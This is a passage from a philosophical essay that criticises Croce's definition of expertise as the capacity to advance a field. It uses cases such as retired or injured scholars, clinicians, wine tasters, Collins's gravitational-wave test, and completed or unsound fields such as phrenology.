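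A scholar can also lose their judgement while still keeping up with the literature. Grundmann points out that people who once had expertise may no longer have it, as when renowned scientists adopt crackpot theories late in their careers or after retiring. His example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who came to deny that a virus causes AIDS. But such a scientist may not have lost all his expertise. Grundmann also notes that a real expert's judgement on one question may come from bias or vested interests rather than expertise. A virologist could be badly wrong about AIDS and still be reliable about how viruses copy themselves. Laypeople should then ignore him on AIDS, but he would still be an expert on viruses in general.

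### Running out of ideas

Of the retired geneticists, Ruth is the hardest case for the definition. She reads as much as Vera does and can explain why a new result matters and which earlier work it overturns. But when she works on an open question, she has no ideas, and she has had none for ten years. More time, money or equipment would not help, so she does not count as an expert under either the ability reading or the situated reading.

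This is hard to accept. If a health ministry wanted advice on the risks of editing embryos, Ruth would be a good person to ask, probably better than an active researcher who knows only one part of the subject.

Croce could say that people still consult Ruth because she is now an epistemic authority for them. But he applies the same term to Loren, the grandmother who explains how fish breathe, so it doesn't distinguish Ruth from Loren. Ruth knows more genetics than almost everyone, including active biologists in neighbouring fields. Croce also says that laypeople would ideally learn from researchers, who have up-to-date information and can direct them to the right issues, but Ruth has that information too and can direct them to those issues.

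A better reply is that Ruth can still contribute. She can referee papers, find the mistake in an experiment, or warn a doctoral student that the same approach failed in 1985. The wording of Croce's condition allows this, since he says that experts contribute by giving true answers to disputed questions, and whether a new result holds up is often disputed. If refereeing counts as contributing, premise 2 is false of Ruth.

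But if judging other people's work is enough to advance a field, almost anyone with a deep and current understanding of the field can do it, and the creativity that Croce requires no longer matters much. The definition would then pick out nearly the same people as one that required only understanding and good judgement. If instead only original results count, as the examples of Marie Curie and Rita Levi Montalcini suggest, Ruth lacks the capacity to advance the field but still seems to be an expert.

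A defender of the definition could insist that Ruth isn't an expert. But suppose she has a twin who knows the same genetics and would give the same answer to every question anyone asks either of them this year. The only difference is that the twin would have a good new idea if she tried. The definition would then count only the twin as an expert. A definition may draw distinctions that nobody can observe, but this one seems irrelevant to the question of whom to rely on, because people who relied on Ruth this year would do no worse than people who relied on her twin.

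### The accident that leaves memory intact

Croce takes the case of the injured scholar from the philosopher David Coady's book *What to Believe Now* (2012). A car accident damages an outstanding scholar's ability to do research and to take in new information, but leaves her memory unharmed. Croce accepts that she keeps her understanding of the field but loses the capacity to contribute to it. His definition implies that she is no longer an expert, though he doesn't say so.

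Coady's own definition implies that the injured scholar is still an expert. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, quotes his view that being an expert is "simply a matter of being well informed about a subject", which means having much more accurate information about it than most people have. The scholar still has all her information after the accident. Coady also describes the expert's practical role as being someone laypeople can go to for accurate answers, and she can still do that.

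Coady's definition seems too generous, however. Most people will never know as much genetics as Helen remembers from 2010, so the definition would probably make her an expert in present-day genetics for the rest of her life. Alexandra objects instead that the definition is too narrow. He thinks people can be experts because they know more than others or because they can do things that others can't, including finding things out. On this looser view, the injured scholar could be an expert in the first way but not the second.

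The case as Croce describes it combines two injuries, and they have different consequences for the definition.

Suppose first that the scholar has lost only the ability to retain new information. Something like this happened to Henry Molaison, who after brain surgery in 1953 could converse and do crosswords but could not form lasting new memories. A week after the accident, the scholar is still up to date and reasons as well as ever. She could find the flaw in a disputed argument in an afternoon. For a longer project, she could use notes and the help of a patient colleague to keep track of her results from one day to the next. So she still has the ability to contribute, even if she has no such colleague.

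Croce says that the scholar has lost the capacity because she can't keep up with her discipline. But someone who can't keep up remains an expert in her field for a while, perhaps for decades if it moves slowly. She then gradually becomes, like Helen, an expert on the field as it stood at a past date.

Now suppose that the accident has also destroyed her ability to do original research, although she can still explain the subject and apply it to unfamiliar cases. She is then in Ruth's position, but got there suddenly. No equipment would help. Suitable conditions can include good health when an illness merely blocks a skill, but she has lost the skill itself. The ability reading therefore implies that she stopped being an expert on the day of the accident. Yet a week later she could explain to a colleague why an unusual sample had given a strange result, as well as she could have before. Intuitively,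 she is still an expert, at least until the field moves on.

### The stroke and the private notation

Grundmann offers two more counterexamples to show that experts may lack abilities that scientific collaboration requires. One is an expert who has just had a stroke and can't speak or write, but still thinks clearly about his domain. The other is a logician who writes his proofs in a private notation that nobody else can understand.

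Eder and Brössel find it hard to evaluate the intuition about the stroke patient. They respond with the example of Stephen Hawking, who worked with assistance. Hawking lost his voice after an operation in 1985, and for a time he could communicate only by raising his eyebrows when somebody pointed to the right letter on a card. Later he composed text on a computer, using a hand switch and eventually a cheek muscle, and a synthesiser spoke it aloud.

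The period before Hawking had the computer is a problem for the situated reading. If he could not have produced a paper in those months, the reading implies that he was not an expert on black holes until he got the computer.

Eder and Brössel's test is whether someone could advance science with the most elaborate help conceivable, such as a mind reader. Grundmann's stroke patient passes, provided that he could do original work before the stroke, because a mind reader would find the thoughts he would otherwise have written down. The stroke stops him from using his ability but does not remove it, so the ability reading correctly counts him as an expert.

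A mind reader is an acceptable form of help because it only passes on thoughts the person already has, but a machine that put all of physics into someone's head would not be acceptable.

Ruth would fail the test, though, because a mind reader would find that she has an excellent grasp of genetics but no new ideas. Eder and Brössel propose the test only tentatively, and Ruth is a good reason to doubt it as a general condition on expertise. It sounds plausible for people who can't speak or write because we assume they have something new to say.

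If the logician could translate his proofs out of his private notation but can't be bothered to, he is merely unwilling to contribute. If he can't put the notation into words, he can't contribute as things are, so he isn't an expert under the situated reading. He is still an expert under the ability reading, because a mind reader or a very patient translator could make his proofs available. He isn't an expert under the record reading, because nobody else has learned anything from his work.

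In an extreme version of the case, nobody could ever follow the logician's proofs, whatever help they had. He would then be unable to contribute on any reading of the definition. But it would also be doubtful that he had proofs at all, since another competent person can normally check a proof. Unrecognized geniuses, whom Grundmann could cite in reply, are experts, but others could check their work if they came across it. This version seems too strange to be a strong objection to the definition.

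### Which cases defeat the definition

In the table, contributing means producing an original result, and everyone except the logician is assumed to have published in the past. Perelman is also assumed to have kept up with the field and retained his skill.

| Person | Record reading | Ability reading | Situated reading | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, retired by choice | Expert | Expert | Expert | Still an expert |
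| Perelman | Expert | Expert | Expert | Still an expert |
| Helen, who stopped reading | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert | Was an expert; now one on the genetics of 2010 |
| Ruth, who has no new ideas | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert | Still an expert |
| Injured scholar who can't retain new information | Expert | Expert until the field moves on | Not an expert without help | Still an expert until the field moves on |
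| Injured scholar who has also lost her research ability | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert | Still an expert until the field moves on |
| Stroke patient | Expert | Expert | Not an expert without help | Still an expert |
| Logician with a private notation | Not an expert | Expert | Not an expert without help | Expert |

Ruth and the injured scholar who has lost her research ability are counterexamples to the definition even on the ability reading, its most plausible version. The stroke patient, the logician and the scholar who has lost only the ability to retain new information are counterexamples on the situated reading but not on the ability reading. Vera, Perelman and Helen are not counterexamples on either reading. The record reading also fails, because it excludes the logician and still includes Helen.

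A defender might revise the definition to require that an expert once had the capacity to contribute and still understands the current field, but this would be hard to justify. The revision would exclude Helen and include Ruth and, until her field moves on, the injured scholar. Yet Ruth could have a colleague who understands genetics exactly as well as she does and judges new work just as reliably, but who has never had an original idea. The revised definition would count Ruth as an expert and exclude her colleague because of an ability that Ruth lost ten years ago and that doesn't affect what either of them can tell anyone today.

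## Practitioners, teachers and connoisseurs who do not publish

Ruth's colleague, who understands genetics thoroughly but has never had an original idea, is not unusual. Many people spend their careers applying or teaching a subject without adding to it. If some of them are experts who could not have added to it however hard they tried, then expertise does not require the capacity to advance a field.

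Several philosophers have raised this objection. Fileva describes someone who understands a subject well enough to teach it in college but lacks the will or creativity to contribute to it. Grundmann mentions an expert on the origin and quality of wine, which is not a scientific domain. Eder and Brössel ask whether Croce must say that most doctors, engineers and architects are not experts, since they use science but typically don't contribute to it. Pongiglione (2026), in *Further Reflections on Epistemic Hubris*, writes that it makes sense to ask a physician about treatment even if the physician has never advanced medical knowledge, and that such a physician is no less reliable as an expert.

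Some of these cases must be described more precisely before they count against the ability reading. Pongiglione's physician has never contributed to medicine, but a family doctor with two thousand patients may have no time for research. If she could do good research given a free year and a grant, she has the capacity and is an expert by Croce's definition. Fileva's phrase "will or creativity" also fails to distinguish lecturers who lack the creativity, and so lack the capacity, from those who lack only the will and still have the capacity, like the chemist who prefers sailing.

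The objection applies only to experts who would find nothing new even under good conditions, but there are probably a great many of them. Good conditions can include time and money but not research skill, so a doctor who would first have to spend three years learning to do research lacks the capacity to advance the field today.

### The lecturer and the wine taster

Suppose Maud lectures in organic chemistry but has no original ideas about it. A student shows her a reaction that has produced almost none of the expected substance. Maud has never seen this reaction go wrong, but she asks how the student dried the glassware and works out that traces of water destroyed one of the ingredients. Denny, who memorised the physiology exam, could do nothing like this in physiology.

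In his first paper, Croce contrasts researchers with teachers, whom he treats as epistemic authorities for their pupils. He adds that trained teachers who can't do research may teach better than great researchers, and that experts who can't teach would serve society better by doing research. This contrast is reasonable for a schoolteacher who stays one chapter ahead of the class, but Maud's expertise doesn't seem to come from her teaching. If she resigned tomorrow and never taught again, she could still work out what had gone wrong in the flask.

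Grundmann's wine expert is a good counterexample, though not quite for the reason he gives, which is that the definition is about scientific progress and wine is not a science. Croce's wording mentions only the epistemic progress of a domain, and knowledge of wine can progress. For example, a taster might establish that the wines of a neglected village improve for forty years, when merchants had assumed they improve for only ten.

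A wine expert doesn't have to be able to advance a research field, which is a problem for Croce. In a blind tasting, the taster names the region and year of a wine whose label is covered. The person who covered the label already knows the answer, so the tasting doesn't increase anyone's knowledge of wine in general. Yet someone who could do this reliably, and could also tell which of two bottles was better made, would be an expert on the origin and quality of wine even if he never noticed anything that other tasters had missed.

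### Open questions and new cases

Maud and the wine taster are good at handling new cases, which nobody has assessed yet but to which settled knowledge applies. Croce's definition, however, seems to require the ability to answer open questions.

Medicine shows most clearly the difference between expertise and the capacity to advance a research field. A man of fifty might see four doctors in two years. One treats his diabetes, another the pain in his knuckles and a third his loss of sex drive, while the fourth compliments him on his winter tan. A fifth, Dr Okoro, suspects that haemochromatosis is causing all four symptoms. In this inherited disease, the body absorbs too much iron and deposits it in the organs, joints and skin. She orders a blood test for iron and then a genetic test, which confirm the diagnosis, and starts treating him by regularly drawing blood.

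Nobody had worked out what was wrong with this man, and doing so took real reasoning. But the diagnosis left medicine unchanged. Physicians have known about haemochromatosis since the nineteenth century, and a doctor in another city who heard about the case would have no new reason to treat her own patients differently. A fairly good test of whether an answer advances a field is whether it gives other people in the field reason to change what they believe or do beyond the case in hand.

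The test is not perfect, because some fields study particular things. An art historian who proves that an unsigned painting is a Vermeer advances art history even if she applied standard methods to a new case, since one aim of the field is to establish who painted what. Doctors try to learn the condition of each patient they treat, but knowing every patient's condition is not an aim of medical research in the same way.

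Croce cannot consistently bring Dr Okoro under the definition by narrowing the domain to this patient's health, where she has certainly made progress. In his reply to Quast, he objects to domains as small as "repairing leaky drain pipes at the Quasts' place" because, he argues, they multiply needlessly and leave nothing objective about expertise.

A better defence is that good diagnosticians could advance medicine if they saw the right patient. In 1981, doctors in Los Angeles reported that five young men had caught a pneumonia that healthy young people hardly ever get. Their report was the first published description of AIDS. The doctors did not know the cause, but they recognised that the cases did not fit any familiar pattern. That ability seems very similar to the one Dr Okoro used.

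This probably shows that more doctors have the capacity than Eder and Brössel's question suggests, but it doesn't cover all of them. Recognizing a known disease behind a confusing set of symptoms is different from suspecting an unknown one. A doctor could be superb at the first and yet always settle for the nearest match when a patient fitted nothing in the textbooks. She would miss a new disease like AIDS, but she would still be right about nearly everyone who came to see her, and it would be strange to say that she was not an expert.

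In American federal courts, a witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and practising doctors with no publications regularly testify as experts. A defender of the definition could still insist that such a doctor is a competent professional and not an expert, but that isn't how courts use the word. Legal usage doesn't settle a philosophical question, but the court's position is much like that of Goldman's novice, because it needs a reliable answer that the jurors can't reach by themselves.

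### Which questions are "new questions"?

Goldman's 2001 wording, which Croce adapted, includes "new questions that may be posed in the domain". A patient poses such a question when he asks what is wrong with him. Goldman seems to accept this kind of question. Eder and Brössel report him as saying that people can check whether a doctor's diagnosis and treatment were correct by seeing how the patient does afterwards, and this treats ordinary diagnosis as a display of expertise. They also quote the philosopher Jimmy Licon, who expects experts to be better equipped than their peers for "novel problems" and to have methods for novel situations. Neither Goldman nor Licon says that the whole field must lack the answer.

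Eder and Brössel argue that experts need something like the ability to advance their field, because this requirement excludes people who can only adopt what others believe. But requiring the ability to handle new cases is enough to exclude them.

When Croce explains why Denny, Loren and Yaos fail the research-based definition, he says that they can't answer new questions arising within their domains, as if this were the same as being unable to advance those domains. If new questions include new cases, Dr Okoro easily meets the definition, but so does anyone with sound independent judgement, and the reference to progress adds nothing. Dr Okoro may well fail if only open research questions count.

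Evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in 1992, urges doctors to rely on clinical research more than on intuition and unsystematic experience. *Expertise in evidence-based medicine* (Wieten, 2018) traces what the movement's leaders have said about expertise. Their early model was a pyramid of evidence with randomised trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. By 1996, after complaints from clinicians, David Sackett and colleagues described clinical expertise as the proficiency and judgement that doctors acquire through practice. They said it showed especially in better diagnosis and in attention to each patient's predicament and preferences. In 2002, Brian Haynes and colleagues said doctors use clinical expertise to balance research evidence against the patient's condition and wishes.

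One of Haynes's examples, as Wieten quotes it, concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Drugs that prevent clots may greatly benefit a patient with a high risk of stroke and a low risk of bleeding, but may do more harm than good to one who bleeds easily. Research can establish the drugs' effects across many patients, but somebody still has to judge what they will do to a particular patient. The movement that insisted most strongly on research came to call that judgement "expertise". Wieten finds the movement unclear, however, about whether expertise is itself a kind of evidence or a way of weighing evidence.

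### Contributory and interactional expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans say that someone has "contributory expertise" if they can do the work of a field. The term sounds like Croce's definition but is broader. Someone has "interactional expertise" if they can't do the work but understand it because they have mastered the field's language by spending a long time among its practitioners.

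Collins's best example is his own experience with the physics of gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. He began interviewing physicists in the field in 1972, and for about a decade from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), he says he could discuss the physics pretty well over dinner, though he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

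In 2006 the sociologist Harry Collins published the results of a test in which a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists from the field then read both sets of answers, with the names removed, and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. *Nature* reported the result under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", but Collins says it was not a hoax, because he understood the questions.

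The test was small, with one sociologist, one physicist and seven questions. Collins ran a more elaborate version in 2015, after he had drifted away from the field. It had eight questions, such as whether one could separate two signals that arrived a second apart, and markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the scores from four gravitational-wave physicists and from two social scientists with no special knowledge of the subject.

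| Who answered | Score from gravitational-wave physicists | Score from social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists (average) | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 19 |

Collins did far better than the astronomers and astrophysicists, who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. He also found that his knowledge was going out of date. On one question, about why a detector should be underground, he was sure the physicists were wrong, but he was relying on an explanation that had been correct ten years earlier. His understanding was lapsing like Helen's understanding of genetics, though he thought a short conversation would have fixed most of the technical gaps.

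#### What "contributory" covers

Some writers read "contributory expertise" as the capacity to advance a field. Wieten defines it as knowing enough to make an original contribution, and suggests using the distinction between contributory and interactional expertise to separate researchers who develop the principles of evidence-based medicine from clinicians who apply them. But if this meant that clinicians had only interactional expertise, Dr Okoro would be like Collins in physics, able to talk about the work but not do it. She diagnoses and treats patients every day, so it would be more accurate to say that she has contributory expertise in clinical medicine and perhaps only interactional expertise in the design of trials.

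The philosopher Jamie Watson writes in *Expertise and Society* that contributory experts contribute to a domain "through research and practice", which is closer to how Collins uses the term. Collins gives the example of tennis, where someone could learn what it is to play just by talking to players. The players are the ones who can actually play, and nobody expects them to advance the theory of tennis. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), Collins goes further and counts speaking one's native language as an expertise alongside gravitational-wave physics, because people acquire both by living among those who already have them. Croce could fairly set aside the tennis players and native speakers, since their expertise lies mainly in performing.

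The physicists are harder to set aside. People may reasonably disagree about whether Collins was an expert in gravitational-wave physics in 2006. If he was, he is a counterexample to the research-based definition, because he could not contribute to the physics. Collins points out that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are often in a similar position.

If Collins was not an expert, the obvious reason is that he couldn't do the calculations or work on the apparatus. Yet a physicist could do both and spend thirty years analysing detector noise by established methods without having an original idea. She can't advance the field in Croce's sense any more than Collins could, but she can do the work, and hardly anyone would deny that she is an expert.

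One could reply that a physicist who reduces noise in a gravitational-wave detector does advance the field, since nobody can detect gravitational waves with a noisy detector. The 2016 paper announcing the first detection had about a thousand authors, and many of them must have done similar work. But the people who poured the concrete also made the detection possible. Croce excludes them by saying that experts contribute by giving true answers to disputed questions, but this also excludes the physicist if she answers only routine questions.

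Watson says that Collins and Evans's account doesn't explain how immersion in a language produces expertise. He also doubts that everyone who can do the work can talk about it well, since a world-class pianist may be poor at discussing music. These are problems for a general theory of expertise, but they don't affect the use of the 2006 test here, which depends only on Collins being able to answer the questions without being able to do the physics.

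### Croce's practitioners and innovators

Croce limited his original definition to cognitive experts, so he could answer some of these cases by saying that practitioners are experts at *doing* something. This reply works for a surgeon's stitching. Haynes's account of clinical expertise also includes carrying out tests and treatments correctly and communicating with patients, both of which are at least partly performances.

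But a diagnosis is a judgement about what is true. Dr Okoro can also justify hers in the way *What is an expert?* requires of epistemic experts, by citing the iron levels, the genetic test and the pattern of symptoms. Diagnosing is a task, but so is proving a theorem, and if performing a task ruled out cognitive expertise, mathematicians would not be cognitive experts either. If Dr Okoro seems a doubtful example because she also treats people, a pathologist who never meets a patient is a clearer one. He looks at tissue and says whether it is cancerous, and his value to the hospital depends on his being right.

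In his 2019 reply to Quast, Croce now recognizes "domain-oriented" experts, who reliably provide some service in a domain. His examples include plumbers, scuba divers, wine tasters, lawyers, doctors, musicians and scholars. These experts can be practitioners or innovators. Practitioners meet the specific needs of people in the community, for example by repairing a pipe, restoring someone's health or performing jazz. Innovators improve the community's capacity to meet such needs, for example by designing a sturdier pipe, developing a cancer therapy or composing jazz. Either role is enough for expertise, and Croce says explicitly that not all practitioners are innovators. He also counts teachers and popularisers of science as "novice-oriented" experts, which he did not do in the first paper.

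These verdicts are much better. Dr Okoro and the wine taster are experts as practitioners, and Maud is at least an expert as a teacher. But it is less clear what remains of the original definition.

Croce could say that the two papers have different subjects, since the first defines cognitive experts and the second discusses experts of every kind. The papers would then be consistent if every practitioner who can't innovate were an expert only at performing. That may be true of the scuba diver, but it is false of the pathologist and of a lawyer who tells a client whether a contract binds her. Their work is judging, and Croce lists both doctors and lawyers as experts, though some of them can't advance their fields.

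He could instead keep the research-based definition but apply it only to cognitive innovators, whom it defines reasonably well. But the first paper was meant to explain what it takes to be an expert, and being an innovator is now only one way to be an expert.

The 2019 reply also makes the appeal to progress look unnecessary. Croce introduced it partly to exclude Loren and Yaos, but the reliability in similar situations that he requires of a plumber would exclude them too, since neither could cope with much beyond the little she has learned. It would also exclude Denny, if the similar situations include physiology questions that were not on the examiners' list. Reliability in new cases therefore excludes everyone Croce wanted to exclude, but not the pathologist.

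Croce describes the reply as far from a comprehensive alternative account, and he doesn't say in it that he has given up the earlier definition. But he can't consistently hold both that the pathologist is an expert and that every cognitive expert has the capacity to advance their field, and the first claim is much easier to believe.

The difference matters to patients. Croce notes that innovators may not be practitioners, and vice versa. If the man with the February tan had looked for someone with research ability, he might have found a laboratory scientist who studies pancreatic cells and knows far more about diabetes than Dr Okoro, but who would never have thought to ask about his knuckles.

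## Fields that are finished, blocked or unsound

Whether someone's work advances a field depends partly on the state of the field. *How intellectual communities progress* (Ross, 2020) gives the example of a scientist who measures the boiling point of mercury today. The scientific community already knows that it is about 356°C, so even a careful measurement is not progress. The same measurement would have been progress before anyone knew the answer.

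Expertise doesn't seem to depend on the field in this way. Suppose two scholars are equally learned, careful and inventive. The first works in a field with hundreds of open questions, while the second works in a field whose last open question was settled by a colleague yesterday. The research-based definition seems to imply that only the first is still an expert, although the second knows more than she did the day before. Helen, the geneticist who stopped reading in 2010, also lost her expertise because her field changed, but that change left her ignorant of things other geneticists know, whereas the second scholar isn't ignorant of anything in her field.

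Croce's wording invites this objection, since nobody can give true answers to questions under dispute if no question is under dispute.

A defender can reply that an expert is someone who *would* contribute if there were open questions and the means to work on them. This reply fits the ability reading, which already allows that the conditions suitable for using an ability may not be the actual ones. How well the reply works depends on why the field has stopped advancing.

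### Blocked fields

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it buried a library at Herculaneum and turned its papyrus scrolls to charcoal. Hundreds are still rolled up because opening them tends to destroy them. In 2023 people used X-ray scans and machine learning to read the first whole word inside one of these rolled scrolls, the Greek for "purple", and papyrologists confirmed the reading.

The papyrologists had not learned any more Greek that year. They could have read the text earlier if someone had been able to show it to them, so the counterfactual reply gives the right result. The missing technology masked their ability, as styrofoam packing masks the fragility of a glass. The situated reading implies that a papyrologist who studied only the unopened scrolls became an expert when somebody else improved a scanner.

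A lack of money can also stop researchers from advancing a field without making them less expert. If a government cancels a space telescope, the astronomers who would have used it don't become any worse at interpreting the images it would have taken.

### Fields that have nearly run out of evidence

Eder and Brössel say the main worry about requiring experts to be capable of new achievements is that some domains may not allow any. Their example is the writings of Roman emperors. They think what a scholar has already learned matters more in such a domain than what she might still find out. But they add that new achievements might be possible even there, for instance if somebody finds a manuscript and has to work out who wrote it.

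In Milan in 1815, the librarian Angelo Mai found letters between the emperor Marcus Aurelius and his tutor Fronto, on parchment that a later scribe had reused for another text. A scholar who had spent thirty years on the emperor's *Meditations* would have had a lot to say about the letters. She would already have been able to interpret such letters in 1814, and she would have had that ability even if none had ever been found.

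A field can also run out of new evidence while questions remain. In 1889 the historian Hermann Dessau argued that a collection of emperors' biographies, supposedly by six authors, was written by one man, at a later date than any of the six claimed. He found the clues in a text that scholars had been reading for centuries, so he didn't need a new manuscript.

So the counterfactual reply works here too. The imagined conditions supply a manuscript, and the scholar still has to do the reasoning.

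### Completed fields

Ross suggests that when a community has settled on the complete answer to every question that makes up its subject, "its work is done". On his account this would be the greatest progress a field could make, but under the research-based definition it would apparently leave the field with no experts.

The theory of the syllogism is a fairly clear example of a completed field. A syllogism is an argument with two premises, such as "All whales are mammals; no mammals are fish; so no whales are fish." There are 256 possible forms, and logicians have long known which are valid (24, if every term applies to something). Someone can still be an expert on syllogisms. She might find one in a politician's speech that no one has analysed before and explain why its conclusion doesn't follow.

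Would she contribute if there were open questions about syllogisms? It depends on how the questions come to be open:

- Everybody else might forget the answers. She could then restore them from memory, but so could Denny, the ski instructor, if he had memorised the list of valid forms. This makes the test too easy.
- She might live before anybody had found the answers. She would then have to do what Aristotle did, and most people who understand his logic perfectly well could not have invented it. This makes the test too hard.
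- The theory might contain some further question that nobody has settled. But there can't be a 257th form. On the standard account of such conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. It would then be true of everyone, including Loren the grandmother, that they would contribute.

A defender of the definition could instead ask how well she would handle the open questions of modern logic. But that would test her expertise in a different and much larger field, and she might fail without being any worse at syllogisms.

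The counterfactual reply is therefore doubtful for completed fields. It may work for the people who completed a field, since they had the ability to advance it. It is harder to apply to their students, who learn all the answers and the reasons for them and can handle any new case. These students never face an open question, so they may never develop the ability to solve one. The definition would then imply that the field has no experts once the generation that finished it has died, even though the students would give the same answers to anyone who consulted them.

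Completed fields may be rare, but Croce's definition is supposed to hold for every domain, so even a small completed one is enough to raise the problem. People have been wrong about which fields are complete. In 1787 Immanuel Kant wrote that logic had not been able to take a step forward since Aristotle and seemed to be finished, but in 1879 Gottlob Frege published a far more powerful system. Frege's work showed that logic as a whole was unfinished, though it did not reopen the question of which syllogisms are valid, and that part of logic was complete.

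### Unsound fields

The physician Franz Gall (1758–1828) believed that each mental faculty had its own organ in the brain, and that a strong faculty had a large organ, which made a bump in the skull. His followers called this system phrenology. According to Grundmann, the astronomer Ptolemy was an expert in his time although he placed the earth at the centre of the universe, but Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull.

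The research-based definition leads to the same conclusion. Phrenologists looked for truths about what particular bumps on the skull reveal, but there are none, so nobody could advance the field by finding them. This is an advantage over any definition that equates expertise with mastering whatever a community of practitioners teaches, which would make Gall an expert because he had mastered phrenology better than anyone.

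However, the counterfactual reply could undermine this result. If skulls did reveal character, Gall might have made many discoveries about it, and most astrologers could say the same about the stars. The defender therefore has to limit the imagined conditions. They may supply money, instruments, manuscripts and perhaps open questions, but they may not make a false method reliable. This limit seems reasonable, because an ability to find things out is an ability to do so in the world as it is. A papyrologist's methods already work on texts she can see, whereas Gall's methods did not work on any skull.

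Someone who is not an expert in an unsound field can still be an expert in another. Gall was also a skilled anatomist who did useful work on the structure of the brain, so he could have been an expert on brain anatomy. Ptolemy wrote a handbook of astrology as well as his great work on astronomy, but he was an expert only in astronomy.

Critics of phrenology pose a different problem for the definition. In 2018 researchers at Oxford tested Gall's claims against brain scans of several thousand people and found no support for them. Phrenologists had once disputed whether a certain bump shows a talent for music, and the researchers correctly answered that it doesn't. On Croce's wording, the people best able to advance phrenology could be the ones who refute it. The definition therefore needs "phrenology" to mean the study of whether skull shape reveals character, because that result would be absurd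 if the word meant the practice of reading character from skulls.

### What counts as progress

These verdicts also depend on what epistemic progress is, and philosophers of science disagree about that. Dellsén, in *Promoting Scientific Progress*, describes four main accounts:

- On the truthlikeness account, which goes back to Karl Popper, science progresses when its accepted theories get closer to the truth.
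- On the problem-solving account of Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, it progresses when it has fewer or less important unsolved problems. The solutions don't have to be true.
- On Alexander Bird's account, progress is the accumulation of knowledge, which requires belief that is both true and justified.
- On Dellsén's own account, progress puts people in a position to understand something better. This doesn't require justification, but the theories or models that people use have to be correct to some extent.

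Croce speaks of true answers, which is stricter than truthlikeness and, because it doesn't mention justification, looser than knowledge.

Ross argues that accounts like Bird's leave out the stages between ignorance and knowledge. His example is Galileo's report in 1610 that the moon has mountains and craters. Many scholars rejected it, so the intellectual community as a whole neither believed nor knew that the moon was rough. Yet the community had clearly made progress. Ross finds three kinds of partial progress here: the community took up an important question, acquired evidence for the right answer, and became more confident in that answer. He thinks each would have counted as progress on its own.

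#### Ptolemy and Newton

Ptolemy and Newton are test cases for these accounts because each advanced his field with a partly false theory. In Ptolemy's theory, the planets move on circles whose centers move along larger circles around a stationary earth. Newton's law of gravitation is extremely accurate for most purposes but slightly inaccurate for the orbit of Mercury.

Jamie Watson objected that a fixed threshold of true beliefs might exclude Newton. In *Expertise and Cognition*, he adds that calling Newton an expert by the standards of his day doesn't help. The truths of physics haven't changed, so beliefs that fall below the threshold today fell below it in 1687 too.

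Newton could advance the physics of his time, so the research-based definition would seem to avoid this problem if Croce did not add that experts contribute by giving *true* answers. If Newton's law of gravitation is not exactly true today, it was not exactly true then. Croce mentions the changing nature of science as a problem for Goldman, crediting Watson with raising it, but requiring "true answers" makes it a problem for Croce's own definition too.

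The table applies each account to the central theories of Ptolemy and Newton, and to Gall's claims about skulls.

| Progress as | Ptolemy | Newton | Gall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers (Croce) | No, except on details such as where a planet will appear | No, if answers must be exactly true | No |
| Truthlikeness (Popper) | Some | A great deal | No |
| Solved problems (Kuhn, Laudan) | A great deal | A great deal | Possibly |
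| Knowledge (Bird) | Roughly where planets will appear, but not why | That the law holds very nearly | No |
| Understanding (Dellsén) | A little | A great deal | No |
| Settled questions, with partial progress from evidence and better questions (Ross) | Some, mainly through evidence | A great deal | Perhaps a better question about the brain |

Ptolemy does better on Ross's account than on Croce's because his book included a catalogue of more than a thousand stars, which later astronomers could use whether or not they believed that the earth moves. But Ross also holds that a community goes backwards when it loses confidence in a true theory. If Ptolemy persuaded some astronomers to give up the idea that the earth moves, then by Ross's standard he set astronomy back in that respect.

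Under the problem-solving account, Ptolemy and Newton easily qualify as experts, but Gall is hard to exclude. Phrenologists had explanations for many differences between people, and they thought these worked. If solutions need not be true, a defender of the account would have to show that phrenology failed to solve its problems by some standard other than truth.

Ross's account may also count Gall as an expert after all. Gall helped to make people ask whether different parts of the brain do different things, which turned out to be an excellent question. In 1861 Paul Broca linked the loss of speech to damage in one part of the brain. Raising the question might count as a contribution to brain science, but it doesn't make anyone competent to read character from skulls.

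#### Making progress and causing it

Dellsén would classify at least part of Gall's influence differently. He separates what *constitutes* progress from what only *promotes* it. An event E promotes progress to the extent that

$$\sum_i \rho(D_i)\,Ch_E(D_i) \text{ exceeds } \sum_i \rho(D_i)\,Ch(D_i).$$

Here each $D_i$ is a possible future course of science, $\rho(D_i)$ is the amount of progress in it, $Ch_E(D_i)$ is the chance that it would come about if E happened, and $Ch(D_i)$ is its chance otherwise. E promotes progress if it raises the expected amount of progress, given these objective chances. A false theory can do this by leading other people to run the right experiment.

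If "contributing to progress" included promoting it, the definition would be far too broad. Ross points out that making coffee for a research group may bring it closer to a discovery, but is not itself progress. Croce therefore has to mean contributions that constitute progress. On Dellsén's account, someone whose only talent is collecting evidence may merely promote progress, while on Ross's account she makes progress herself. Two philosophers could therefore accept Croce's definition and still disagree about whether someone who compiles star catalogues is an expert.

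The choice of an account of progress also affects which fields count as complete. In 1880 John Venn published the overlapping circles now called Venn diagrams, which let people see at a glance whether a syllogism is valid. This was progress on Dellsén's account because it put people in a position to understand the subject better, even though it added no true answers about which forms are valid. A field with no open questions may therefore still have room for better explanations, which some of its experts could provide. This helps Croce with part of the problem of completed fields, but it brings his definition closer to one based on teaching. It also leaves out someone who understands syllogisms thoroughly but can't improve on Venn's diagrams.

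### When advances become harder to make

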